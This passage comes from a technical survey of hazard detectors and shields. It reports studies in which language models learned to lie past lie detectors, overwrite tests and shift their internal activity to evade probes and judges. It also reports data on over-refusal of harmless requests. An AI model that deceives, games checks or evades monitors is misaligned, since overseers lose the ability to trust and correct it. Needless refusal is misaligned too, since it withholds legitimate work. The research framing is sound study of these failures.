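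Training did directly favor wrong programs when every passing attempt in a group was wrong, which happened in about one in eight of the groups with any passing attempt. This was apparently too rare, or the errors too varied, to have a measurable effect. The study makes no claim about larger models or longer training, either of which might lead to a trick that works on many problems.

### Lie detectors

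When a detector targets misconduct, the behavior it misses usually does earn extra reward, because designers add such detectors when misconduct increases reward. Cundy and Gleave studied models that could please people by lying to them in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). In one example, an assistant knows that an app showed unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The dataset has about 65,000 such cases, each with a truthful answer and a lie.

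The researchers trained a simple lie detector on the internal activity of a language model, using 5% of the cases. They then simulated people who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a detected lie −1. They trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model.

How often the trained model lied depended sharply on the share of the dataset's lies that the detector caught. The model lied in 8% of its answers in one run where the detector caught 95% of the lies, and in 93% of its answers in another where it caught 57%. The change came at a detection rate of about 70–75%, below which the model lied in more than 85% of its answers.

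If the misses had been random, the change should have come much later. With a detection rate of q, a lie earns on average

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q.

A lie earns more on average than the 1 point for the truth only if the detection rate is below one third. At a detection rate of 57%, a lie would earn 0.29 points on average, so the model should have told the truth. False alarms do not affect the calculation, because in this setup a truthful answer earns 1 point whether or not the detector flags it.

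The comparison is rough because the model learned from a reward model that only approximates these values, and KL regularization also affected what it learned. Cundy and Gleave expect the exact threshold to depend on the dataset. But systematic misses would produce a difference in this direction. The detector almost never caught the lies that the trained models told, while the detection rate describes only the lies in the dataset.

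Strong KL regularization could keep a model honest even with a mediocre detector. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak KL penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. With the weakest penalty, the model's answers all followed a single template, which shows that even a narrow gap in a detector can be enough for a model to exploit on every question.

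The training method also mattered. In the results so far, the model generated several answers of its own and learned which of them scored well. When Cundy and Gleave instead used a method that learns only from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset, lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. That model never tried new lies, so it had little chance to learn which ones the detector would miss.

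### Detectors of cheating

Many researchers study cheating on programming tasks because a program can check for it. In the main experiment by Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B could earn full reward by overwriting the tests. Before training, it solved only about 20% of the problems honestly. When trained without a detector, it learned to cheat in all ten runs.

The researchers tried two kinds of detector. One was a probe, a small classifier trained on general examples of deception that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that reads the response. They subtracted 3 points for each flag, as many as a passing solution earned. Most runs still ended in cheating. On honest problem-solving, the models finished slightly above their starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

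For comparison, the researchers simulated detectors by reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated detectors that were 90% and 70% accurate did at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Random errors at 90% accuracy are tolerable because the agent's reward averages out over many attempts. A program that ran earned 0.5 points, and one that passed earned 3 more. When cheating usually began to rise sharply, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded.

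- Cheating: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points
- Honest work: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points

At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 points for cheating and 0.65 for honest work, so cheating scores higher. The real detectors did no better than this one, which shows how much their systematic errors weakened them.

The model first got past the probe by using forms of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Later, after cheating had become common, the model's internal activity changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Against the judge, the model increasingly surrounded its cheating with explanations and signs of legitimacy. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34% on the same responses, so the judges seem to miss many of the same kinds of cheating.

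Another study from the same month found the opposite. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems with three known loopholes. Their detector also reads the model's internal activity. They prepared it with examples written by another language model before GPT-OSS-20B had begun to cheat, then left it unchanged. When they used it to reduce rewards, cheating stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the models solved more new problems honestly than models trained without it. A simple probe trained on the same examples did about as well.

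Several differences could explain the contrast, and neither study tests them all. The most obvious is the detector's initial quality. Wong and colleagues trained their probe on general deception, and it missed 49% of the cheating in a test set from the programming task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their detector on the loopholes it would have to catch. In a test on 553 responses from a cheating model, it caught every response labeled as cheating and raised 14 false alarms. Their penalty also canceled the reward for passing the tests when a response had many flags. Their model was larger, and its instructions described the loopholes and told it not to use them.

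A result from Wong and colleagues supports the first explanation. They trained another probe on responses from three runs in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated the runs with this probe as a penalty, no cheating broke out and the model's internal activity did not shift to avoid the probe. In seven runs with the training problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating well, but the internal activity did shift. So the model may be learning to avoid a detector even while its visible behavior is good.

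How training uses the detector's score also matters. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's successful runs, the score affected only the reward. They also tried adding it directly to the training objective, so that each step adjusted the model's internal workings to lower the score. After 720 steps of this, the detector no longer flagged known examples of cheating when they were given to the model. It still caught nearly all of them when the model had been trained through the reward alone.

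### How large should the penalty be?

A flagged cheat has to earn less than an honest attempt, even one that fails. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show what happens when it doesn't. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts, so that cheating would be common. A solution earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, a cheat with a detector score of 1 still earned half a point, and at λ = 1 it earned 0, the same as an honest failure.

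| Penalty weight λ | Share of passing solutions that cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 2–3% |
| 10 | 1–5% |

These figures are for detectors that read the model's internal activity as it writes code, over 120 training steps. The mix of training problems differed somewhat between settings. With the larger penalties, honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the model did not simply give up. At λ = 1, two detectors that had looked similar produced different results after longer training. Cheating fell to zero by steps 260 to 360 with one, while 51% of passing solutions still involved cheating with the other.

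A large penalty does not help if the agent can easily fool the detector. Jiang and colleagues also tested a detector that uses only the words in the code, again with λ = 10. At first it distinguished cheating from honest solutions well. By step 240, 46% of passing solutions in training were cheating, and the detector ranked solutions worse than chance because the model had changed the wording of its shortcuts. Another detector, which read the model's internal activity and had no influence on this training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

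Wong and colleagues tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct solution. The smallest did not stop the cheating, because the model could accept the penalty. Larger penalties stopped more of it, but as the penalty made up more of the total reward, the model's internal activity shifted further from what the probe could recognize. This correlation was weak (−0.24), compared with −0.65 between the size of the detector's contribution and cheating. At the highest weight, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, the model produced only wrong answers in 40% of runs, because the surest way to earn reward was to keep the probe's score low.

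### How sensitive should the detector be?

Wong and colleagues also varied the threshold at which the probe raises a flag. On a test set from the programming task, the three settings had these error rates:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 87% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 49% | 9.6% |
| Low | 12% | 39.7% |

The high threshold makes the probe nearly complete, but using it as a penalty did not reduce cheating. Lower thresholds worked better, even though a low threshold flags two in five honest solutions. The researchers recommend accepting many false alarms to catch more cheating.

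The researchers applied this advice to a second task, in which a model gives medical advice and can earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In a test, the original probe missed 82% of such answers and flagged 10% of good ones, and it had no effect on the model's behavior. The researchers lowered the threshold until the probe missed 25% and flagged 48% of good answers. They also used easier questions and replaced the penalty with screening. Agreement with wrong diagnoses then fell by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the partial reward, while accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The lower threshold explains only part of this result, because the other two changes also contributed.

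### Screening compared with penalties

In the programming task, when the probe was the detector, dropping flagged attempts completely prevented the shift in internal activity that penalties had caused. But the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, because nothing discouraged those. When the judge was the detector, dropping flagged attempts had no advantage over penalizing them.

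Screening did not close the existing gaps, as in the earlier example with four attempts, but with the probe it kept them from growing. It therefore suits a detector that misses little at the start but would be easy to corrupt. In a third task, writing short biographies, the probe missed a lot, and replacing the penalty with screening made the results slightly worse.

### What separated the harmful cases from the harmless ones?

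Missed hazards existed in nearly all of these experiments, so their existence cannot explain the differences. Extra reward explains more of them.

| Experiment | Did the misses recur? | Did missed behavior earn extra reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner, early blocker | Yes | Yes | Deaths rose late in training |
| Random checker errors, up to 30% | No | No | Small losses |
| Arithmetic with built-in blind spots | Yes | Yes | Plateau or collapse |
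| Original MBPP tests | Yes | Rarely | No growth in errors |
| Lie detector, below 70–75% detection | Yes | Yes | Lies in over 85% of answers |
| Probe or judge as a penalty (Wong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Most runs cheated |

The extra reward from cheating also depends on how often the model can succeed honestly. A trick that always works adds much more reward for a model that solves 20% of its problems than for one that solves nearly all of them. Wong and colleagues tested this by training the model without a detector on easier problems, 49% of which it could already solve. Six of the ten runs ended in cheating, compared with all ten on the hard problems, and the cheating started about 70 steps later on average. Designers may find it easier to make honest work more rewarding than to find the last gap in a detector.

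The experiment doesn't show how much of the success in Pong and Space Invaders came from the good detector and how much from the agents' weak incentive to evade it. Neither game rewards the forbidden behavior, so the agents had little reason to search for gaps. But the catastrophes were also simple to recognize, and the Pong blocker worked even against an agent inclined to enter the forbidden zone.

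A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work once the model could change its behavior to suit the detector. In the biography task, the probe caught 68% of the made-up facts in its test data but only about 30% of those the model produced as the problem developed. In the programming task, four judges had similar accuracy before training, but models trained against the most capable judge ended up solving 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the standard judge. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's detector stayed highly accurate, but only testing it on the trained model could show this.

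Training time also matters, since a model has to find a gap before it can exploit it. In Road Runner, the agent took 16 million frames to find a way around the blocker. The longest run with the leaky tests lasted 800 steps, with models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. A stronger model might find a general trick sooner, or it might solve so many problems legitimately that the trick is no longer worth learning.

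## What does an agent lose when safe states are flagged?

Detector A, the sound one from the thousand-plan example, flags all 100 hazardous plans and 300 of the 900 safe ones. The agent's loss from these false alarms depends mostly on which safe plans are flagged.

Suppose a shield blocks every plan that A flags, and the agent has trained long enough to find the best plan left. Suppose also that the reward for a safe plan is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best of n safe plans then has a reward of n/(n + 1) on average. With no false alarms, the agent chooses among all 900 safe plans and can expect 900/901, or 0.9989. If A's false alarms are unrelated to reward, the agent chooses among 600 safe plans and can expect 600/601, or 0.9983. Blocking a third of the safe plans therefore reduces its expected reward by less than a tenth of a percent.

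If the 300 false alarms instead fall on the 300 plans with the highest rewards, the best plan left is the 600th from the bottom. Its average reward is 600/901, or about 0.67. The false-alarm rate and the precision are the same as before, but the loss is about 600 times as large.

A weaker link between reward and false alarms gives an intermediate result. For example, if the chance of a false alarm is the square of a plan's reward, a plan with reward 0.5 has a 25% chance and one with reward 0.9 has an 81% chance. The average chance is still one third.

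| Which safe plans A flags | Expected pay of the best permitted plan |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9989 |
| A random third | 0.9983 |
| A third on average, more often the better-paying ones | 0.97 |
| The best-paying third | 0.67 |

Random false alarms do little harm here because hundreds of other plans earn nearly as much reward as the best one. With only three safe plans, blocking one at random lowers the expected reward of the best available plan from 0.75 to 0.67.

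### Why the best safe plans are often close to hazards

In many tasks, reward and danger increase with the same quantity. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes at 2 m/s² on a dry floor and half that on a wet one, and has 1 meter in which to stop. It can safely drive at up to √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 meters per second on the dry floor and √2, or about 1.41, on the wet one. A detector that cannot distinguish the two floors must flag every speed above 1.41 to be sound. On the dry floor, its false alarms are the speeds between 1.41 and 2, which are the fastest safe ones. These false alarms lower the robot's top speed there by 29%.

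A safety margin flags safe actions near the edge of the hazard set. Whenever reward keeps rising up to that edge, the flagged actions include the best safe one. Learned detectors have a similar problem because they tend to flag whatever resembles a hazard. False alarms are closer to random when their source is unrelated to the task, such as an analyzer that treats the two occurrences of x in x − x as different numbers.

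### Cut-off regions and dead ends

The plans in the example are independent, so a false alarm on one leaves the others available. States are different because an agent has to pass through some to reach others. Suppose a warehouse has two rooms of 50 floor cells each, joined by a single doorway cell. If all 101 cells are safe and the detector flags only the doorway, its false-alarm rate is about 1%, but a robot that starts in one room loses the doorway and the entire other room.

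Even a low rate of random false alarms can close a long route. If a detector has a 5% chance of flagging each safe cell, a corridor of 20 cells with no way around it has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of staying open. With a second corridor of the same length, the chance that at least one is open rises to 59%. In an open hall, the robot can usually go around a flagged cell, so the same false alarm rate adds a few steps to its route.

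False alarms can also leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the robot enters a one-way aisle where stopping is a hazard too, because other robots follow close behind. If the detector wrongly flags the last cell, a robot in the cell before it may neither advance nor stop. The designer can flag that cell as well, but then the cell before that one becomes a dead end. The flags spread back until they reach a place where the robot can take another route, so one false alarm at the end of a 20-cell aisle becomes 20. If the aisle starts at the robot's charging station, the robot can never leave the station.

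Computing a shield as a game does this backward step automatically, so every state the agent can reach has at least one permitted action. A detector trained on examples or patched by hand doesn't guarantee this, so it needs a fallback rule for states where every action is blocked, such as allowing the least risky action.

### Permissiveness

Researchers call how many policies a shield lets the agent follow its permissiveness. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines this for Markov decision processes, which give the probability of each next state after each action. A shield allows a policy if it never changes any of that policy's choices. It is fully permissive if it allows every safe policy, which is completeness applied to policies.

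If the designer tolerates no risk, the classical shield is both sound and fully permissive in the model. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot always be both once the designer tolerates some risk. Their proof uses a model with five states, which one can picture as a warehouse. A coin flip sends a robot to the north or south aisle. In either aisle, it can drive carefully, which never causes a collision, or recklessly, which always does. The designer accepts a collision probability of up to 50%.

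| Policy | Collision probability | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Careful in both aisles | 0% | Yes |
| Reckless in the north only | 50% | Yes |
| Reckless in the south only | 50% | Yes |
| Reckless in both aisles | 100% | No |

Suppose the robot is in the north aisle and chooses to drive recklessly. The shield can observe what the robot does in the north but not what it would have done in the south. A fully permissive shield has to let the robot proceed, because it may be following a safe policy that is reckless in the north but careful in the south. For the same reason, the shield has to allow reckless driving in the south. But then it also allows the policy that is reckless in both aisles, so it is unsound. Sensors that give the same reading in safe and hazardous states cause a similar problem, except that here a safe policy and an unsafe one produce the same run.

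Heck and colleagues describe three kinds of shield that each give up part of the ideal:

- An optimistic shield supposes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield cannot see. It adds up the extra risk of the agent's choices, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and intervenes when the total would exceed the limit. In the warehouse, each reckless choice adds 50% × 100% = 50%, so the shield allows both. It is fully permissive but unsound.
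- A pessimistic shield supposes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It therefore blocks reckless driving in both aisles. It is sound, but it raises false alarms on two safe policies.
- A saturated shield lies between them. It is sound, and it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsound. In the warehouse it might allow reckless driving in the north only, or in the south only.

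There are usually many saturated shields, and soundness gives no reason to prefer one over another. If reckless driving saves ten minutes in the north and one minute in the south, the designer should pick the shield that allows it in the north.

In the four-step task from the discussion of risk thresholds, action A is safe, B carries a 10% risk, and the total risk may not exceed 10%. If the agent doesn't randomize, the optimistic shield allows B from the start and blocks it after the agent has chosen it once, because a second B would bring the total to 19%. The pessimistic shield blocks B until the last step, since the agent might otherwise go on to choose B every time. Both shields keep the total within 10%, but an agent that needs B early can succeed only under the optimistic one.

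To build a shield that is sound without being so strict, Heck and colleagues start with one that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a list of choices that the agent has made or wants to make, each with the run that led up to it. For each choice, they calculate the highest risk that any agent could create if the shield also allowed it. They allow the choice if that risk is within the limit and otherwise leave it blocked. The result depends on the order of the list. In the warehouse, whichever reckless choice comes first is allowed, and the other then stays blocked.

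The shield can also grow while the agent is operating, but only between runs. If it grew during a run, a robot would get permission to be reckless wherever it was sent, north or south, and every run would end in a collision. A new risky choice is therefore always blocked the first time the agent makes it.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on small simulated tasks. The table shows the share of choices that each shield allowed at a 20% risk limit when agents ignored safety.

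| Task | Risk with no shield | Classical shield | Built from a list | Built during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 93.6% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 20.7% | 65.6% | 53.8% |
| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 16.0% | 74.3% | 73.3% |

In the corridor, the agent was already within the limit without a shield, so every intervention was a false alarm. The classical shield still overruled 98% of the agent's choices, because it blocks any action that adds even a tiny risk. The pessimistic shield was also overly conservative in these tests.

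The constructed shields did not always help. In the corridor, they allowed only about 20% of choices at a 10% risk limit, and no more than the classical shield at a 5% limit. They did not help an agent that moved at random on the small drone map, probably because each addition to the shield applies to one specific run and such an agent rarely repeats a run. The method also requires a full model of the task, and the share of allowed choices does not measure how much reward the agent loses.

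### Refusals of harmless requests

The most extensive measurements of false alarms come from language models. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If we treat a refusal as a flag, answering a harmful request is a missed hazard, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm, which researchers call over-refusal. A common test for over-refusal is OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound risky.

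Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured refusals before and after safety training. They started with a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. To keep it helpful, they mixed in about 22,000 ordinary instructions with normal answers. In another version, they replaced those instructions with 248 harmless requests, made by removing the harmful part from the harmful ones.

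| | Before training | With ordinary instructions | With harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses OR-Bench's hardest harmless requests | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Refuses school mathematics problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refuses database queries | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Answers harmful requests (Sorry-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The model in the middle column is close to a detector that flags everything. Adding the 248 harmless versions removed most of the absurd refusals, but the model still refused more than half of the requests that sounded risky, and it missed more of the harmful requests.

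Xue and colleagues trace the false alarms to wording that harmful and harmless requests share. A request for help with making a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and training links these phrases with refusal too. To test this, they gave the model the training requests with the harm removed. After training on harmful requests alone, the model refused all of these harmless versions, up from 4% before training. When most of the training weight went to ordinary instructions, it refused 71%. Rewording the harmless versions to share less wording with the originals lowered that to 45%.

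Training on correct examples reduces the problem but does not solve it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes rose together during ordinary safety training. Afterward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered only 34% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. Adding look-alikes to the training data raised this to 53%. Training the model to tell the two kinds of request apart before the safety training raised it to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful requests hardly changed (94% compared with 95%). The model had become better at detecting harmful requests, not just more lenient, although a judge rated the quality of its answers slightly lower.

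Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why correct labels are not enough in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. In the model they examined, harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were distinguishable in some middle layers but increasingly overlapped in deeper ones. Harmful examples all changed the model's parameters in much the same direction, so their effects added up and made the model more likely to refuse look-alikes too. Correctly labelled look-alikes changed the parameters in more scattered directions. This fits the results of Lu and colleagues, though overlap in a picture of a model's activity is only suggestive evidence about what the model can distinguish.

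Comparing models shows that a high false-alarm rate does not buy safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models whose weights are publicly available. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, which also includes truly harmful requests:

| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Answers harmful requests unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
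| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A designer who makes a given model refuse less by moving its detector's threshold still trades one error for the other, but the comparison across models hides this tradeoff because the models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The rates of unsafe answers are less certain than the refusal rates, because they varied considerably with the language model that judged the responses.

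False alarms were more common for some groups than for others. On a collection of statements about social groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor refused to respond to a message expressing pride in being Jewish. A detector can therefore have a low average false-alarm rate but a high rate for the people or subjects that come up most often alongside harm.

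These are small models, and several are years old. Larger commercial models can do much better. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models while still responding harmlessly to most harmful requests. But commercial developers also use separate classifiers, which can reintroduce false alarms. When safeguards blocked a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the request went to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this happened on about 8% of tasks in a broad set of tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

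In some subjects, valuable requests resemble hazardous ones. For example, a programmer who wants to repair a security flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model made false alarms less harmful, since the user still got an answer. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

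A developer may knowingly accept such false alarms. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it chose a "wider safety margin" because the model was better at hacking, and that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. Without the classifiers, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic also offers the model with looser safeguards to vetted users, so people with a legitimate need can avoid some false alarms.

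### Why false alarms persist

Researchers can study over-refusal because they can look at a refused request and see that it was harmless. An agent behind a shield usually cannot check a flagged state this way, because it never enters the state and nothing happens that would reveal a mistake. When the detector misses a hazard, the agent enters the state and something goes wrong, which engineers can notice and correct. Engineers who update a detector only after accidents will therefore keep adding flags and have little occasion to remove any.

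*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter. People see the spam that reaches their inbox and can report it, but they rarely look in the spam folder, so the filter gets little feedback on the real messages it put there.

Learning theorists call this situation apple tasting. A learner receives apples one at a time and tastes or discards each one. It wants to taste the good apples and discard the rotten ones, but it can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it.

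| Apple tasting | Hazard detection |
|---|---|
| Taste the apple | Don't flag the state, and let the agent enter |
| Discard the apple | Flag the state |
| Taste a rotten apple (a "false positive") | Missed hazard |
| Discard a good apple (a "false negative") | False alarm |

David Helmbold and colleagues introduced the problem in 2000 and proved a bound on the number of mistakes, which Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate. Take a learner that finds out the truth after every round, and suppose it makes at most M₊ missed hazards and M₋ false alarms. One can convert it into a learner that finds out the truth only about unflagged states, and whose expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at most

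M₊ + 2√(TM₋).

With T = 10,000 and both M₊ and M₋ equal to 3, the original learner makes at most 6 mistakes. The bound for the converted learner is 3 + 2√30,000, or about 349.

A simple scheme shows where the square root comes from. The converted learner follows the original one, but whenever the original flags a state, it tries the state anyway with a small probability p. This leads to three kinds of mistakes:

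- The original learner's own missed hazards, at most M₊.
- False alarms that go unnoticed. It takes about 1/p of them before a trial exposes one and the learner can correct itself. Since it needs at most M₋ corrections, this adds up to M₋/p mistakes.
- Flagged states that the learner tries and that really are hazardous. There are at most T flagged states, so this adds up to pT.

The sum is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives the bound. In the numerical case, p is 1.7%, and the unnoticed false alarms and the hazardous trials each contribute up to 173 mistakes.

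### How fast the mistakes grow

Raman and colleagues show that if the correct rule is known to belong to a given class, the number of mistakes the best learner makes either stays constant or grows in proportion to √T or T. With full feedback, the √T case cannot occur.

Two of the paper's examples show that the problem is asymmetric. If exactly one state is hazardous and the learner doesn't know which, it can flag nothing until it hits the hazard and then always flag that state, so it makes at most one mistake. If exactly one state is *safe*, a learner with full feedback can flag everything until it finds out that one of the flagged states was safe, and it again makes at most one mistake. Without feedback on flagged states, the learner can flag the safe state every time that state comes up and never find out. The expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to √T.

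When only one state is safe, a learner can keep both false alarms and hazards tried to about √T over T rounds by counting how often each state appears. With T = 10,000, it flags each state the first 99 times it appears and tries it on the 100th. It therefore raises at most 99 false alarms on the safe state, and it tries at most 100 hazards because each trial takes 100 rounds. Errors grow in proportion to T when the class of rules is so rich that even full feedback doesn't help.

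Until recently, nearly all known methods relied on random trials. Chase and Mehalel show that a learner can do without randomness, though for some classes its mistake bound then has an extra factor of √log T. The gap is larger when the labels contain errors, so a learner that never tries flagged states unpredictably is much easier to mislead. If the best rule is wrong k times, mistakes in the √T class grow roughly as k + √T with random trials and as √(kT) without them. For k = 100 and T = 10,000, that is 200 versus 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

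So far, the environment has decided which state comes next. An agent that moves around by itself has more control, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order, though it still gets no feedback on what it leaves untried. The paper compares this to a company that decides which applicants to interview and finds out nothing about the others. There are now four possible rates: constant, growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, roughly the square root of that number, and proportional to it. Choosing the order helps with some classes, but by the paper's criterion the example with one safe state stays at about the square root.

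### When the agent cannot afford to try

Textbooks on reinforcement learning recommend exploration, which means sometimes taking actions that look bad to find out whether they are. The apple-tasting bound depends on it. Of the 349 mistakes in the numerical case, up to 173 are hazards that the learner enters on purpose. Such mistakes are acceptable in a spam filter, which can let an occasional suspicious message through. A robot that tries 1.7% of the hazardous stairwells its detector flags will fall, on average, after the detector has flagged about 58 of them. The fall ends the robot's learning, whereas the bound assumes that the learner can continue after every mistake.

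One can give hazards a higher price. If entering a hazard is as bad as c false alarms, the best version of the scheme tries flagged states less often, and the part of the bound that comes from flagged states rises from 2√(TM₋) to 2√(cTM₋). A learner that never tries a flagged state raises at most T false alarms. Trying therefore gives a better guarantee only if

c < T/(4M₋),

which is about 833 in the numerical case. If a hazard is worse than 833 false alarms, the learner has a better guarantee if it leaves its false alarms uncorrected. The limit rises with T, so a long-lived system has more reason to explore, but no T is long enough if the hazard destroys the system or kills someone.

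The mistake counts also don't distinguish entering a hazard from raising a false alarm. In the example with one hazardous state, the learner's single mistake is to enter the hazard. With any finite list of possible rules, a learner can likewise make all its mistakes by entering hazards. Suppose the designer has ten candidate rules and knows that one is correct. A bold learner enters any state that at least one remaining rule classifies as safe. Each hazard it enters eliminates at least one rule, so it enters at most nine. It never raises a false alarm, because the correct rule is never eliminated.

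A sound learner must flag every state that any of its ten remaining rules classifies as hazardous, so it enters only states that all ten classify as safe. Nothing it finds there can eliminate a rule, so after 10,000 rounds it still has the same ten rules and raises the same false alarms.

A sound learner can do better only if it has information that the apple-tasting model leaves out. Heck and colleagues can remove a false alarm by calculation because they have a complete model of the task. A simulator lets an agent try flagged states without harm, insofar as the simulator is accurate. An agent might also measure how close it came to danger and gradually expand the set of states it knows to be safe, or ask a person about a flagged state before entering it.

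## How do sound and complete checkers compare as training signals for the same network?

Image classifiers allow a direct comparison because researchers have trained the same network on the same pictures against both kinds of checker. The hazard is a small change to a picture that changes the network's label for it, such as a slight shift in some pixels that changes the label from "frog" to "truck". Researchers set a limit, ε, on how far any pixel value may move. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 allows a shift of up to two levels, and ε = 8/255 allows up to eight. A picture is in a network's hazard set if some permitted change makes the network misclassify it.

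An attack search looks for a permitted change to a picture that makes the network give a wrong verdict. Like program testing, it finds only real failures but can miss some, so a checker that flags only successful attacks is complete but unsound. Another kind of checker computes bounds that contain every output the network could produce under any permitted change. It passes a picture only if the bounds rule out a wrong verdict, so it is sound but usually incomplete.

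An exact answer is possible in principle, but the problem is NP-hard, and exact verifiers can take impractically long on large networks. They start from bounds that are quick to compute and split undecided cases into smaller ones. Specialists call them "complete" because they would eventually decide every case. With a time limit, they remain sound if engineers count undecided pictures as flagged.

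### Two approximations of the worst case

Training for robustness is a min–max problem. The inner part finds the permitted change that does the most damage, and the outer part adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that damage:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x′ is the changed picture, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that training tries to lower. Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with the loss on a picture that an attack has found. Certified training replaces it with a loss calculated from bounds. The true value lies between them:

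loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from bounds.

The most common bounds come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies the interval arithmetic described earlier for programs to a network layer by layer. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input, x = 10, which may change by up to 2. Its first layer computes a = max(0, x − 9) and b = max(0, 9 − x). Its second layer computes the margin m = 6 − a − 5b, which is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The network classifies the input correctly if m is positive.

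| Quantity | Interval | True values |
|---|---|---|
| x | [8, 12] | 8 to 12 |
| a | max(0, [−1, 3]) = [0, 3] | 0 to 3 |
| b | max(0, [−3, 1]) = [0, 1] | 0 to 1 |
| m | [6 − 3 − 5, 6] = [−2, 6] | 1 to 6 |

The interval for m includes negative numbers, so the checker flags the input. This is a false alarm. The value −2 would require a = 3 and b = 1 together, but a is positive only when x is above 9, and b only when x is below 9.

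A one-step attack makes the opposite error. At x = 10, raising x lowers the margin, so the attack jumps to x = 12 and finds m = 3, but the lowest margin is 1, at x = 8. If the constant in the formula were 4 instead of 6, the attack would find a margin of 1 and pass the input, although the margin at x = 8 would be −1.

The two errors push training in different directions. Let the margin be 6 − pa − qb, where p and q are positive weights that training can change.

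| Checker | Passes the network if |
|---|---|
| One-step attack | p < 2 |
| Exact verifier | p < 2 and q < 6 |
| Interval bounds | 3p + q < 6 |

Training against the attack does not limit q, because b is zero at the input the attack finds. Training against the bounds limits both weights, but it excludes half of the weight pairs that make the network robust. If some of the excluded pairs would have classified ordinary pictures better, the network loses accuracy with no gain in safety.

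### What the trained networks are like

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a seven-layer network with many methods under the same conditions. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small steps to raise the loss while staying within the limit ε.

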